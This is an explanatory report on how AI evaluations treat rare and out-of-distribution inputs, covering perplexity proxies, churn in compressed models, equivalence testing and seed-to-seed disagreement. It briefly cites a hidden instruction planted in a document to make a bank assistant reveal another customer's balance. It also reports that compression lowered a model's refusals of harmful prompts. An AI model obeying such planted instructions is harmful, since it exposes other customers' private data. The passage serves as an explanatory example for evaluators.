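# Rare and out-of-distribution inputs in AI evaluation: what benchmarks reveal about where models differ

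## What counts as a rare input, and what counts as disagreement?

To evaluate an AI model, people give it a set of inputs and compare its outputs with something they trust. For a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the inputs are pieces of text called prompts, and a test may contain anywhere from a few hundred to a few million of them. A benchmark is a test that its makers fix and publish so that people can use it on many models. Even the largest benchmark covers a tiny part of what users could type, so the result depends on which inputs the makers chose. If two models answer common questions alike but uncommon ones differently, a test with few uncommon questions will show almost no difference between them. To measure how often this happens, an evaluator has to decide what makes an input uncommon and what makes two outputs different.

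### Three distributions

In this report, a distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs. The training distribution covers the data a model learned from, the deployment distribution covers real use, and the test distribution covers the evaluation set. An input can be common in one and almost absent from another. For example, thousands of users may ask about last night's football result, which can't appear in training data collected last year. Nineteenth-century sermons fill many pages of the training data, but hardly anyone asks a chatbot for one.

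Deployment distributions also vary by product. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. According to Entrepreneur's *Here's How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI*, programming accounted for only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, compared with 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. The comparison is rough because the first figure covers all messages and the second covers only work, but coding questions are clearly rarer on ChatGPT than on Claude.

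Whether an input is "rare" or "out-of-distribution" depends on which distribution is meant. A region is a set of inputs that share a stated feature, such as topic, language, difficulty or membership in a cluster of similar texts. A rare input comes from a region that makes up a small share of the deployment distribution. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that is absent or nearly absent from a named distribution, usually the training data.

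*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some researchers reserve "out-of-distribution" for classes that never appeared in training, while others include changes of style, context or domain. The boundary is even harder to draw for models trained on most of the public web, as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) acknowledges.

### Rare, unfamiliar, difficult and hostile inputs

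An input can be rare, out-of-distribution, difficult or adversarial. It can have several of these properties at once, but none of them implies another. For an assistant on a bank's website, a question about how to close the account of a relative who died abroad is rare, though the answer may be a routine form. A message in a dialect with almost no written record is out-of-distribution relative to the training data. Customers ask every day which of two mortgages will cost less over 25 years, but the question is difficult. An adversarial input is one that somebody designed to cause a failure, such as a document with a hidden instruction to reveal another customer's balance.

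Rarity is easy to confuse with difficulty, because many uncommon tasks are also complicated. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) separates the two by comparing common and rare tasks of equal complexity. For example, a shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in Internet text than a shift of 12, but the two are equally hard to decode. On Pig Latin, a word game with several versions, GPT-4 scored 42% on the most common version and 23% on a rare one.

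A year later the gap had narrowed. The follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), found that OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length, scored about equally on common and rare variants. The difference came back on harder tasks, such as sorting a list into reverse alphabetical order when every word began with the same letter. Scores near 100% on the easier tasks had hidden it. Both models are now several generations old, so the percentages are out of date, but the method of holding complexity fixed while varying frequency still applies.

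A rare output to a common input is a separate case, and it takes two forms. First, the correct answer may itself be an improbable piece of text. On one cipher task, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one; for o1, the figures were 92% and 47%. Second, the model may occasionally produce an unusual response, since chatbots pick their words partly at random. The elicitation probability of a behaviour is the probability that a given prompt produces it when the model's response is sampled. If one response in 100,000 to a request for a pasta recipe contained dangerous advice, the input would be ordinary and the output rare. To measure that rate, an evaluator would need many more samples of the same prompt rather than stranger prompts.

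### Why nobody can look up how rare a text is

With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of twenty pieces. Almost any prompt longer than a greeting appears once in a company's logs or never, and a count of one or zero is little help in estimating how probable a prompt is. Outsiders also usually cannot see the training data. Evaluators therefore use proxies for rarity, each of which misses something.

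The most common is the likelihood that a language model assigns to the text, normally expressed as perplexity. For a text of N tokens (word pieces) u₁ … u_N,

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁) ).

A model that assigned equal probability to k possible next tokens at every step would have a perplexity of k, so low perplexity means predictable text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, checked this measure on OLMo, a model with public training data, by counting how often each run of six tokens occurred in that data. Perplexity fell as the counts rose, with a correlation of −0.69. That is decent support for the measure, but the correlation compares averages over a dozen versions of one dataset, so it is weaker evidence about any single prompt. Negating the statements left average perplexity unchanged even though it reversed whether each one was true.

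Dull text also tends to get low perplexity. Among the continuations in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), one made up of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities, and a well-formed sentence that used "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest. Perplexity depends more on style than on subject. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021), it separated film reviews from reviews of businesses almost perfectly (98.7 on a scale where 50 is chance), but separated news on familiar topics from news on new ones only weakly (60.2).

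Better models would not solve the whole problem. In many dimensions, the point with the highest density is not typical. Nearly all draws from a 784-dimensional standard normal distribution, for example, lie about 28 standard deviations from its centre, where the density is highest. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) gives this example and also reports that models trained on one set of images assigned higher densities to images from another. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) proved a stronger result for continuous data: a reversible change of coordinates can reorder which points look unusual, or make every point equally dense, without losing any information. This is possible because density is probability per unit of volume, and a change of coordinates can stretch some areas and squeeze others.

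The proof does not apply directly to strings of text, which are discrete, but it is relevant to the second stand-in, embedding clusters. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that similar texts lie close together. Evaluators group prompts by these numbers and count the traffic in each group. The groups depend on what the embedding model treats as similar, and two prompts that differ by a "not" or by one digit in a drug dose may end up in the same group. The choice of coordinates matters even for plain tables of measurements. *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (2026) measures the share of test points that lie inside the smallest convex shape around the training points. In a reduced set of coordinates, the share was between 46.0% and 99.6%, depending on the dataset, but for one dataset it dropped to 1.3% when all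 14 features were used.

Frequency counts require access to the training corpus, and they count specific wordings rather than tasks. Because the same task can be worded in many ways, *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) inserts artificial tasks into training data at known rates instead of trying to count natural ones.

Metadata, such as a language tag, topic label or date, gives exact counts, but only of features that someone recorded. In practice, researchers combine indirect measures of rarity. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images and text, argues that its images are out-of-distribution based partly on rules about their content and partly on their low overlap with the training data of open models.

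### Two definitions applied to the same photographs

The choice of definition can change which method looks better. Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, studied examples that are uncommon within the training distribution rather than absent from it, and described a recipe that covers many earlier benchmarks. The designer takes extra information C about each example, writes a yes-or-no rule φ that uses C to mark examples as out of context, and keeps only the marked test examples. In a wildlife-photo benchmark, C is the camera's ID number and φ marks photos from cameras missing from training.

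They then applied two rules to one collection of photographs. Each task was to tell whether a particular object was present. A co-occurrence rule marked a photograph as hard if the object appeared without the large things that usually surround it, or if those surroundings appeared without the object. A "gist" rule compared the photograph's captions with typical captions for that object. They set the thresholds so that both rules marked the same number of photographs in each task, but the two sets differed. A photograph of cows standing on pavement was hard under the co-occurrence rule because there was no grass, but not under the gist rule, because the cows were the subject of the picture. A photograph of a giraffe with cows on the grass behind it was hard only under the gist rule.

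Madras and Zemel compared ordinary training with group DRO, a method that minimises the loss on whichever group of training examples has the highest loss. They also ran both on Waterbirds, a set of artificial images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The scores below are for hard examples; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Definition of a hard example | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Lead |
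|---|---|---|---|
| Gist of the scene | 0.826 | 0.849 | 0.023 |
| Co-occurring objects | 0.865 | 0.911 | 0.046 |
| Bird on the "wrong" background | 0.691 | 0.929 | 0.238 |

Group DRO's lead on Waterbirds is ten times larger than its lead under the gist rule. For fire hydrants, it leads under the co-occurrence rule (0.946 against 0.913) but trails under the gist rule (0.823 against 0.840). This is probably because its training groups combined the object with its strongest context cue, which is close to how the co-occurrence rule and Waterbirds define a hard example. Some of its lead therefore reflects a match between the training groups and the test definition. The evidence comes from image classifiers of 2021, and the size of the effect may not carry over to language models, though evaluators of language models are also free to choose C and φ.

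### References, agreement and error

A reference is what an evaluator compares an output with. It may be a correct answer, as in arithmetic, or a specification, such as a rule that the bank's assistant must never quote an interest rate without its end date. It may also be a human judgement, on which people can disagree, or another model, including an earlier version of the same one. Comparing models requires no answer key and can be done on millions of real prompts, which makes it attractive for searching sparse regions.

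Disagreement is an imperfect measure of error. If a question has one right answer and two models answer differently, at least one of them is wrong, but models that agree may share a mistake. Shared mistakes are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on a leaderboard of 71 models answering four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. The rate was higher for more accurate models. Using one model's answers as the key for grading others inflated weaker models' scores, because the key contained the same errors.

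*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a figure of 87% for shared wrong answers. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Agreement, even among many models, is therefore weak evidence of correctness.

The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which two models, or a model and its reference, give different outputs by a stated measure. The rate depends on the measure as well as the models. Two chatbots asked for a pasta recipe will almost never produce identical text, so comparing them letter by letter would give a rate near 100%, while checking whether both recipes work might give 2%. Because responses vary from sample to sample, a model compared with itself also has a disagreement rate above zero, which is the sensible baseline.

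### A worked example with three regions

Suppose the regions do not overlap and together cover all of deployment. Write w_r for region r's share of the traffic and d_r for the disagreement rate inside it. The overall disagreement rate D is then

D = Σ w_r · d_r.

The following invented figures describe two models that nearly always agree on common inputs and often differ on rare ones.

| Region | Share of traffic (w) | Disagreement rate (d) | Contribution (w × d) | Share of all disagreement |
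|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 94% | 1% | 0.94% | 57% |
| Uncommon | 5% | 6% | 0.30% | 18% |
| Rarest | 1% | 40% | 0.40% | 24% |
| All | 100% | | 1.64% | |

The rarest region accounts for 24% of the disagreement but only 1% of the traffic. The common region has a low disagreement rate, but it still accounts for more than half of the disagreement because it is so large. A region's share of the total depends on its size as well as its rate, so a high rate in a sparse region doesn't imply a large share, or vice versa.

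A test set replaces w with its own shares of items from each region. If it leaves out the rarest region and keeps the other two in proportion, the same two models disagree on 1.25% of items. If each region supplies a third of the items, they disagree on 15.7%. A region with few or no test items is a coverage gap, a term that *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) applies to ranges of question difficulty. The 15.7% figure is a poor estimate of how often users will see the models disagree, but the equal-share test has far more items from the region where the models differ most.

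Random sampling from real traffic gets each region's share right on average, but it can still miss all the disagreements from the rarest region. Each item has a 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004 probability of being one of those disagreements. A sample of 500 independent draws would contain two on average, but the probability that it contains none is 0.996⁵⁰⁰, or about 13%. In that case, the evaluator would see about six disagreements in total instead of the expected eight. Because the total varies by about three in either direction by chance, the evaluator couldn't detect the omission from the total alone.

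## Can two models with the same score behave differently?

A benchmark score records how many questions a model answered correctly, but not which ones. Two models can therefore have the same score even though each answers some questions correctly that the other gets wrong.

Compressed models provide the clearest evidence that two models with the same score can behave differently. Developers often shrink a model after training to make it cheaper to run, usually by quantization, which stores each of the model's internal numbers in 4 or 8 bits instead of 16. The compressed copy should behave as much like the original as possible, so the original is an obvious reference for comparison.

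### How opposite changes cancel

In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) quantized reward models, which score chatbot responses so that developers can train on or select the better ones. They tested the models on RewardBench, where a model has to pick the better response in each of 2,985 pairs. One original scored 88.41% and its 4-bit copy scored 88.38%, but the copy failed on 60 pairs that the original got right and succeeded on 59 that the original got wrong. Both models got 2,579 of the other pairs right and 287 wrong.

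| | Copy right | Copy wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 2,579 | 60 | 2,639 |
| Original wrong | 59 | 287 | 346 |
| Total | 2,638 | 347 | 2,985 |

The net accuracy difference is (59 − 60) / 2,985, or −0.03 percentage points. Churn, the share of items that exactly one of the two models gets right, is (59 + 60) / 2,985, or 3.99%. The accuracy difference is close to zero because the two off-diagonal cells nearly cancel, even though 119 decisions changed. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting the top-left cell, the items that both models get right, and finds that it often reveals a change in behaviour when accuracy does not.

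### How much room a benchmark leaves for disagreement

When every item has one correct answer, the two error rates limit how often the models can disagree. Call the error rates e_A and e_B, and the disagreement rate D. Then

|e_A − e_B| ≤ churn ≤ D ≤ e_A + e_B.

The lower limit holds because the models disagree on every item that only one of them gets right, and the gap between their scores can't exceed the share of such items. D can exceed churn because two models can give different wrong answers to the same item. The upper limit holds because at least one model must be wrong whenever they disagree.

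Two models that each score 70% can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 60% of the items. If each scores 99%, they can disagree on at most 2%. A nearly saturated benchmark, one on which the best models get almost everything right, can therefore show very little disagreement between them. This limit applies only to the benchmark's own items, so the models may still differ on inputs the benchmark doesn't cover. It also doesn't apply to open-ended tasks, where two good answers can differ.

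Two models' error rates limit how often they can disagree but don't predict how often they do. Given their error rates, the smallest reward model that Shewale and colleagues tested and one type of 4-bit copy of it could have disagreed up to 27.0% of the time, but they disagreed 6.8% of the time. For the largest model, the maximum was 10.1% and the actual rate was 1.2%. The actual rate fell by a larger proportion than the maximum, so the lower maximum alone doesn't explain why the larger model changed less.

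### Flips in compressed models

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "flips" for answers that change from correct to incorrect, or the reverse, after a model is compressed. The flip rate is the same quantity as churn. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy differed from that of the 16-bit originals by no more than about 2%, but flips reached 13.6%. Flips exclude changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised the figures by a further 20–40% on multiple-choice tests.

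Dutta and colleagues explain the near balance between corrected and lost answers by the margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. Small disturbances overturn narrow preferences more easily. For one Llama 2 model on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, the average margin was 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. A 4-bit copy of that model changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. The higher rate among wrong answers helps offset the fact that a good model has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, and that a wrong answer changed at random on a four-option question has only a one-in-three chance of becoming right.

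This brings gains and losses closer together but doesn't make them equal. Shewale and colleagues' main comparison covers six reward models and four quantization methods, and in all 24 combinations the quantized copy lost more correct decisions than it gained. The closest split was 60 lost to 59 gained, and the widest was 265 to 101, which lowered accuracy by 5.5 points.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, looked for cancellation in 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task, using public evaluation files that list results item by item. Median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median net accuracy difference of 2.2 points. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different items right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 questions went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong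 to right. Exact ties are more likely to occur by chance on a set that small, and median churn across the 145 comparisons was 7.2%.

Median churn was 13.7% in comparisons involving community compressions of models from 2023 and 4.8% in those involving newer releases from a single vendor. The net difference shrank by almost the same factor, so churn was 5.2 times the net difference in both groups. Newer compression changes fewer answers, but the change in score still understates how many change by about as much as before. Neither group is a random sample, since both depend on which results people chose to publish.

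Singh also audited claims that a compressed model is as good as its original, taken from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation. Of 17 claims, 16 met the audit's rules. None of the 16 stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent, and none came with item-by-item results for the relevant tasks. Five gave too little information for a numerical check. Singh calculated that ten of the other 11 rested on enough items, using a 2-point margin that Singh supplied. Whether the eleventh did depended on an assumption about churn. Singh did not conclude that any of the claims were false, only that outsiders could not check them.

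Scores are even less informative for choosing between two compression methods. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used 4-bit methods, both use a small sample of text to determine how to round a model's numbers. Singh applied both methods to each of four models five times, using a new sample each time but the same one for both methods. The tests were MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method scored higher depended on the sample.

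Three of those five reversals occurred on GSM8K, where 1,000 questions were too few to separate the methods. The average over five samples was more stable than any single run. For the smallest model on GSM8K, however, the methods differed by 9.7 points and their order never changed. A single run can therefore reveal a large difference between methods, but it is unreliable when the difference is small.

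### Testing for equivalence

A statistical test on few items may be unable to detect a difference between two models, so a non-significant result does not show that they are equivalent, though evaluators sometimes conclude that it does. Suppose a compressed model loses five correct answers and gains two on a 50-question benchmark. McNemar's test, which compares those two counts, gives p = 0.45, which is far from significant. However, the observed loss is 6 percentage points, and a 90% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 3.

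An equivalence test assumes that two models differ by enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. The evaluator first declares a margin m, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The models count as equivalent if the data rule out both a loss and a gain larger than m. The usual version tests for each separately at a 5% error rate, so the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference has to lie between −m and +m.

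The number of items needed depends on churn. Score an item +1 if only the second model gets it right, −1 if only the first does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the net accuracy difference. If the true difference is zero, the variance of each score equals the churn rate p, because the squared score is 1 on changed items and 0 on the rest. With n items, the standard error is √(p/n). Singh's formula for the required number of items is

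n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · p / m².

Singh applies it to GPTQ and AWQ copies of one model, which scored 74.28% and 73.70% on GSM8K. Only the GPTQ copy was right on 9.12% of questions and only the AWQ copy on 8.54%, for a churn of 17.66%. Their answers differed on 28.7% of questions, including about 11% where they gave different wrong answers. With a margin of 2 points, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.1766 / 0.0004, or 2,730 items. The evaluation had 1,000, which gives a 90% interval of about ±2.2 points for a single pair of models, so the copies could not have passed the test even if their scores had been identical.

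The figure of 2,730 items is too low to give the 80% chance of passing that Singh describes when the true difference is zero. The calculation uses 0.842, which gives each of the two tests an 80% chance, but the models have to pass both, and the chance of that is only 60%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives an 80% chance overall and raises the requirement to about 3,780 items. The same correction would add 39% to the requirements in Singh's audit, so some of the ten claims that had enough items might no longer have enough.

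A harder benchmark can need fewer items. In Singh's collection, median churn was 14.0% on MMLU but 4.8% on GPQA, a set of very difficult questions on which the models scored lower. GPQA therefore needs about a third as many items as MMLU for the same margin. Halving the margin has a larger effect, quadrupling the number of items needed.

Passing an equivalence test shows only that two models have similar accuracy. For the reward model in the table above, the 90% interval for the accuracy difference runs from −0.6 to +0.6 points, so the copy would pass even with a margin of 1 point. Yet 119 of its decisions differed from the original's. An evaluator who wants the copy to behave like the original also has to limit churn, the number of decisions that change.

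### Which answers change

Compression mostly changes answers the original model was already unsure about. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested two models that choose from fixed lists of options, for instance to decide what a bank customer is asking for. Before compression, the smaller model gave its top option a probability below 0.7 on 16% of 31,275 questions. Those questions accounted for 86% to 100% of the changed answers, depending on the type of compression. But one 4-bit copy also changed 11 of the 18,125 answers to which the original had given a probability of at least 0.9.

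Shewale and colleagues describe the same pattern mathematically. Let m now stand for the difference between the scores that the original gives to two responses. Assume that quantization adds a random error with standard deviation σ to that difference. The preference then reverses with probability

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A preference one standard deviation from a tie reverses 16% of the time, and one at two standard deviations reverses about 2% of the time. In 30 combinations of reward model and data or method, at least 89% of the flips fell within two standard deviations of a tie. The formula is less reliable for the total number of flips. It predicted too many for every reward model, and for one chatbot acting as a judge it predicted 23.6% when the actual rate was 37.6%.

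*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) tested the margin without assuming a formula. Depending on the compression method, there was a 72% to 99% chance that an item whose answer changed had a smaller original margin than one whose answer stayed the same. An evaluator can compute these margins from the original model alone, on real traffic and without an answer key, to see how many inputs are close to a tie.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 altered copies of 19 language models with their originals, giving both the same preceding text at each step. The share of steps at which the most likely next token changed was close to the total variation between the two models, which is the amount of probability that moved from some tokens to others. The median ratio was 1.05. For example, if compression moves 2% of the probability on average, about 2%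 of the top choices change.

### Are the changes only noise?

Some churn would occur even without compression. Restarting a server or processing requests in different groups can affect the order of a model's calculations, and the resulting small rounding differences can change a close decision. When Blagojevich and Sunderland measured this on 2,400 of their questions, restarts and changes of software or grouping altered between 0% and 0.92% of decisions. Compression to 4 bits altered between 3.5% and 5.8%.

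The 8-bit result was less clear because variation between runs could account for the smallest effects of compression. The mildest 8-bit compression changed 21 decisions in the smaller model and 25 in the larger one, while restarting a 4-bit server changed 20 and 22. These measurements come from one type of hardware and two related models, with only two or three runs of each restarted version.

Random sampling makes chatbots vary even more. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, ran an unmodified model twice on 40 difficult maths and programming tasks. On 9 of them, one run succeeded and the other failed, a baseline churn of 22.5%. The scoring method can also change results. When Singh changed the rule for extracting the final answer from a response, one unchanged model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

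Even a genuine change may do no harm. Shewale and colleagues point out that nothing is lost when a decision changes on a pair where the model was guessing. When reward models chose the best of 16 ordinary maths solutions, compression caused 104 harmful changes and 80 helpful ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When the choices included persuasive wrong solutions, one quantization method produced 146 harmful changes and 54 helpful ones. With another model family and method, helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones. Kaplan found that a model's certainty about a word predicted whether a faster version would change it, but was almost unrelated to how much the change affected the rated quality of the response, so changes to close decisions can still matter.

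In Blagojevich and Sunderland's full set, a 4-bit copy of the larger model answered only six fewer questions correctly than the original, but 436 answers changed from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right. Whether the gains make up for the losses depends on the use. If a bank uses the model to route requests, a customer whose request now goes to the wrong department isn't helped by another customer's request going to the right one.

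Refusals of harmful requests are a clearer case. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compressed the working memory that models use while writing and tested them on 320 harmful prompts. One model's refusal rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4% with 4-bit compression. The percentages imply that it answered 23 of the 114 prompts it had previously refused and refused about 16 it had previously answered, but the new refusals do not undo the harm from the new answers.

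### Different models that fit the data equally well

Even without compression, several models can perform almost equally well on a task but make conflicting predictions about individual cases, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) compares a baseline model with its competitors, defined as all models of the same type that perform at most ε worse. It uses two measures that Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun introduced in 2020 for yes-or-no predictions. Ambiguity is the share of cases whose prediction changes under at least one competitor. Discrepancy is the largest share that any single competitor changes. If five competing credit models each reverse a different 2% of a bank's loan decisions, ambiguity is 10% and discrepancy is 2%.

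Watson-Daniels and colleagues extend both measures to estimates of risk, where two models conflict on a case if their estimates differ by at least a chosen amount. In one of their examples, two models with nearly equal performance make the same yes-or-no prediction on every case, but for one case the first estimates a risk of 9.3% and the second 40.0%. In experiments on artificial data, conflicts were more common for outliers near the boundary between the two classes and for members of minority groups.

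That result gives some reason to expect more disagreement on unusual inputs, but it comes from simple classifiers. The churn figures for compressed language models come from ordinary benchmark items, such as exam questions, maths problems and banking requests, so they do not show whether churn is higher or lower on inputs that are rare in deployment. *ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that compression damaged knowledge of obscure subjects more than broad knowledge, but it compared scores and did not count how many individual answers changed.

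## Does disagreement concentrate on rare inputs?

Training corrects a model's mistakes on the examples it sees, so models trained on many examples of a task tend to give similar answers. Where examples are scarce, many ways of answering fit the data equally well, and two models may learn different ones. This is the main reason to expect more disagreement on rare or unfamiliar inputs. However, models can also share tendencies that lead them to the same answer on an input neither has seen.

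Researchers have mostly tested this with inputs outside the training distribution. Such inputs are not always rare in deployment, so the results apply only to rare inputs that are also out-of-distribution.

### Why sparse data leave room for disagreement

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. Their simplest example is a simulated epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/T, where β is the transmission rate and T is the average number of days a patient is infectious. Early case counts determine the growth rate but not the individual values of β and T. For example, β = 0.3 with T = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does β = 0.7 with T = 2. In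 the simulation, models that matched the early data equally well forecast peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of T at which the fitting procedure started.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in real genetic data. They built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from a person's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together in groups, so each model could use a different variant from each group. The models performed about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, but varied far more on non-British participants. A model's performance on the British participants barely predicted its performance on the others (the rank correlation was 0.135).

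For language models, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, prove a limit on how far two models A and B can differ:

average difference ≤ η + √(κ_A · ε_A / 2) + √(κ_B · ε_B / 2).

The left side is the total variation between the two models' responses, averaged over the test prompts. η is the same quantity for the responses the two models were trained to give. ε measures how much a model's responses to training prompts differ from the ones it was trained to give. κ is the largest factor by which any kind of prompt is more common in the test data than in the training data.

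Suppose both models had the same target, so η = 0, and ε = 0.01 for each. If the test has the same mix of prompts as the training data, κ = 1 and the models can differ by at most 14%. Now suppose every test prompt comes from a region that supplied 1% of the training prompts. Then κ = 100 and the limit is 141%, which rules nothing out because the difference can't exceed 100%. Since the theorem gives only an upper limit, we need experiments to find how much models actually differ where training data are sparse.

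### Training the same model many times

One way to find out is to train the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the order of the training examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) did this with 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained each copy on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

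On ordinary MNLI questions, the copies were almost interchangeable. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. Of the 9,815 questions, all 100 copies got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test with sentences on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made only from its words. A model that relies on this would conclude from "the doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on such swapped sentences ranged from 0% to 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

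The copies behaved fairly consistently on five of HANS's six broad categories but differed greatly on the sixth, which contains sentences where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. This is probably because a model could do well on MNLI either with the shortcut or with some grasp of grammar. Later work by Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this explanation. They found that the copies that did well on these sentences and the copies that failed occupied two separate areas of low training error. The seed apparently determined which of these two solutions a copy reached.

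D'Amour and colleagues ran a similar experiment on image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger model first trained on a much bigger collection of images. They tested the models on familiar images from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and on unfamiliar ones from ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

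| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |
| Disagreement on ImageNet | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Disagreement on ImageNet, ObjectNet's classes only | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| Disagreement on ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

For the same classes of object, disagreement doubled from ImageNet to ObjectNet for ResNet-50 and nearly tripled for BiT. But the models made far more mistakes on ObjectNet. Dividing disagreement by the error rate gives 0.66 on ImageNet and 0.69 on ObjectNet for ResNet-50, and 0.46 and 0.53 for BiT. Disagreement therefore rose roughly in step with error. ObjectNet is both harder and less familiar, so the experiment can't show which caused the increase.

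Two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on about half of the ObjectNet photographs, yet the standard deviation of the copies' scores was only 0.2 percentage points. As with the compressed models, gains and losses on individual items cancelled out. Scores varied more on some other unfamiliar inputs. When D'Amour and colleagues pixelated the ImageNet photographs, for example, the standard deviation rose from 0.1 points to 2.4. An evaluator who compared only scores would have noticed the divergence on pixelated images but missed most of it on ObjectNet.

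Seeds can also affect social biases that a benchmark score does not measure. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a larger BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. Every version's scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. They then measured whether each version rated sentences about a profession, such as doctor, as more similar to sentences about a man or a woman. The correlation between these gender associations and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions.

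Some variation between seeds is only sampling noise, particularly on small test sets. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs of BERT on a small dataset of sentence pairs. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For a larger BERT, the standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of that variation was not due to the limited size of the test set.

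Rare groups usually supply few test items, so sampling noise can make models seem to differ more on them. In D'Amour and colleagues' study, ten skin-condition classifiers varied more on some skin types than on the whole test set. Chance could easily explain the extra variation for one type, with 437 images (p = 0.29), but was a less plausible explanation for another, with 798 images (p = 0.03). But sampling noise can't account for the 66-point range among the BERT copies.

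### Which images a compressed network gets differently

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, compared image classifiers with and without pruning, a form of compression that sets a chosen share of a network's weights to zero. They trained 30 classifiers at each level of pruning and recorded the most common label each group gave to an image. They counted an image as affected if the pruned and unpruned groups had different most common labels. Using groups reduces the influence of any single random seed.

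Removing 30% of the weights lowered average accuracy on ImageNet only from 76.68% to 76.46%, but it changed the most common label on 1,819 of 50,000 images. Removing 90% lowered accuracy to 72.60% and changed 5,136 labels. The smaller counts need some caution, because networks stored at 16-bit precision were only 0.03 points less accurate than the originals but still gave a different most common label on 2,019 images. On many of these images, two labels may have been nearly tied, so the most common one could have changed even without compression.

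Unpruned networks scored about 40% on the affected images and 77% on the full test set. Part of that gap comes from how the images were selected, because when pruned and unpruned networks label an image differently, at least one group is wrong. Hooker and colleagues also asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images, half of them affected by pruning.

| Property of the image | Affected | Unaffected |
|---|---|---|
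| Several objects, so several labels fit | 59% | 40% |
| Needs a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab | 44% | 9% |
| Label wrong or impossible to determine | 20% | 9% |
| Blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted | 14% | 14% |

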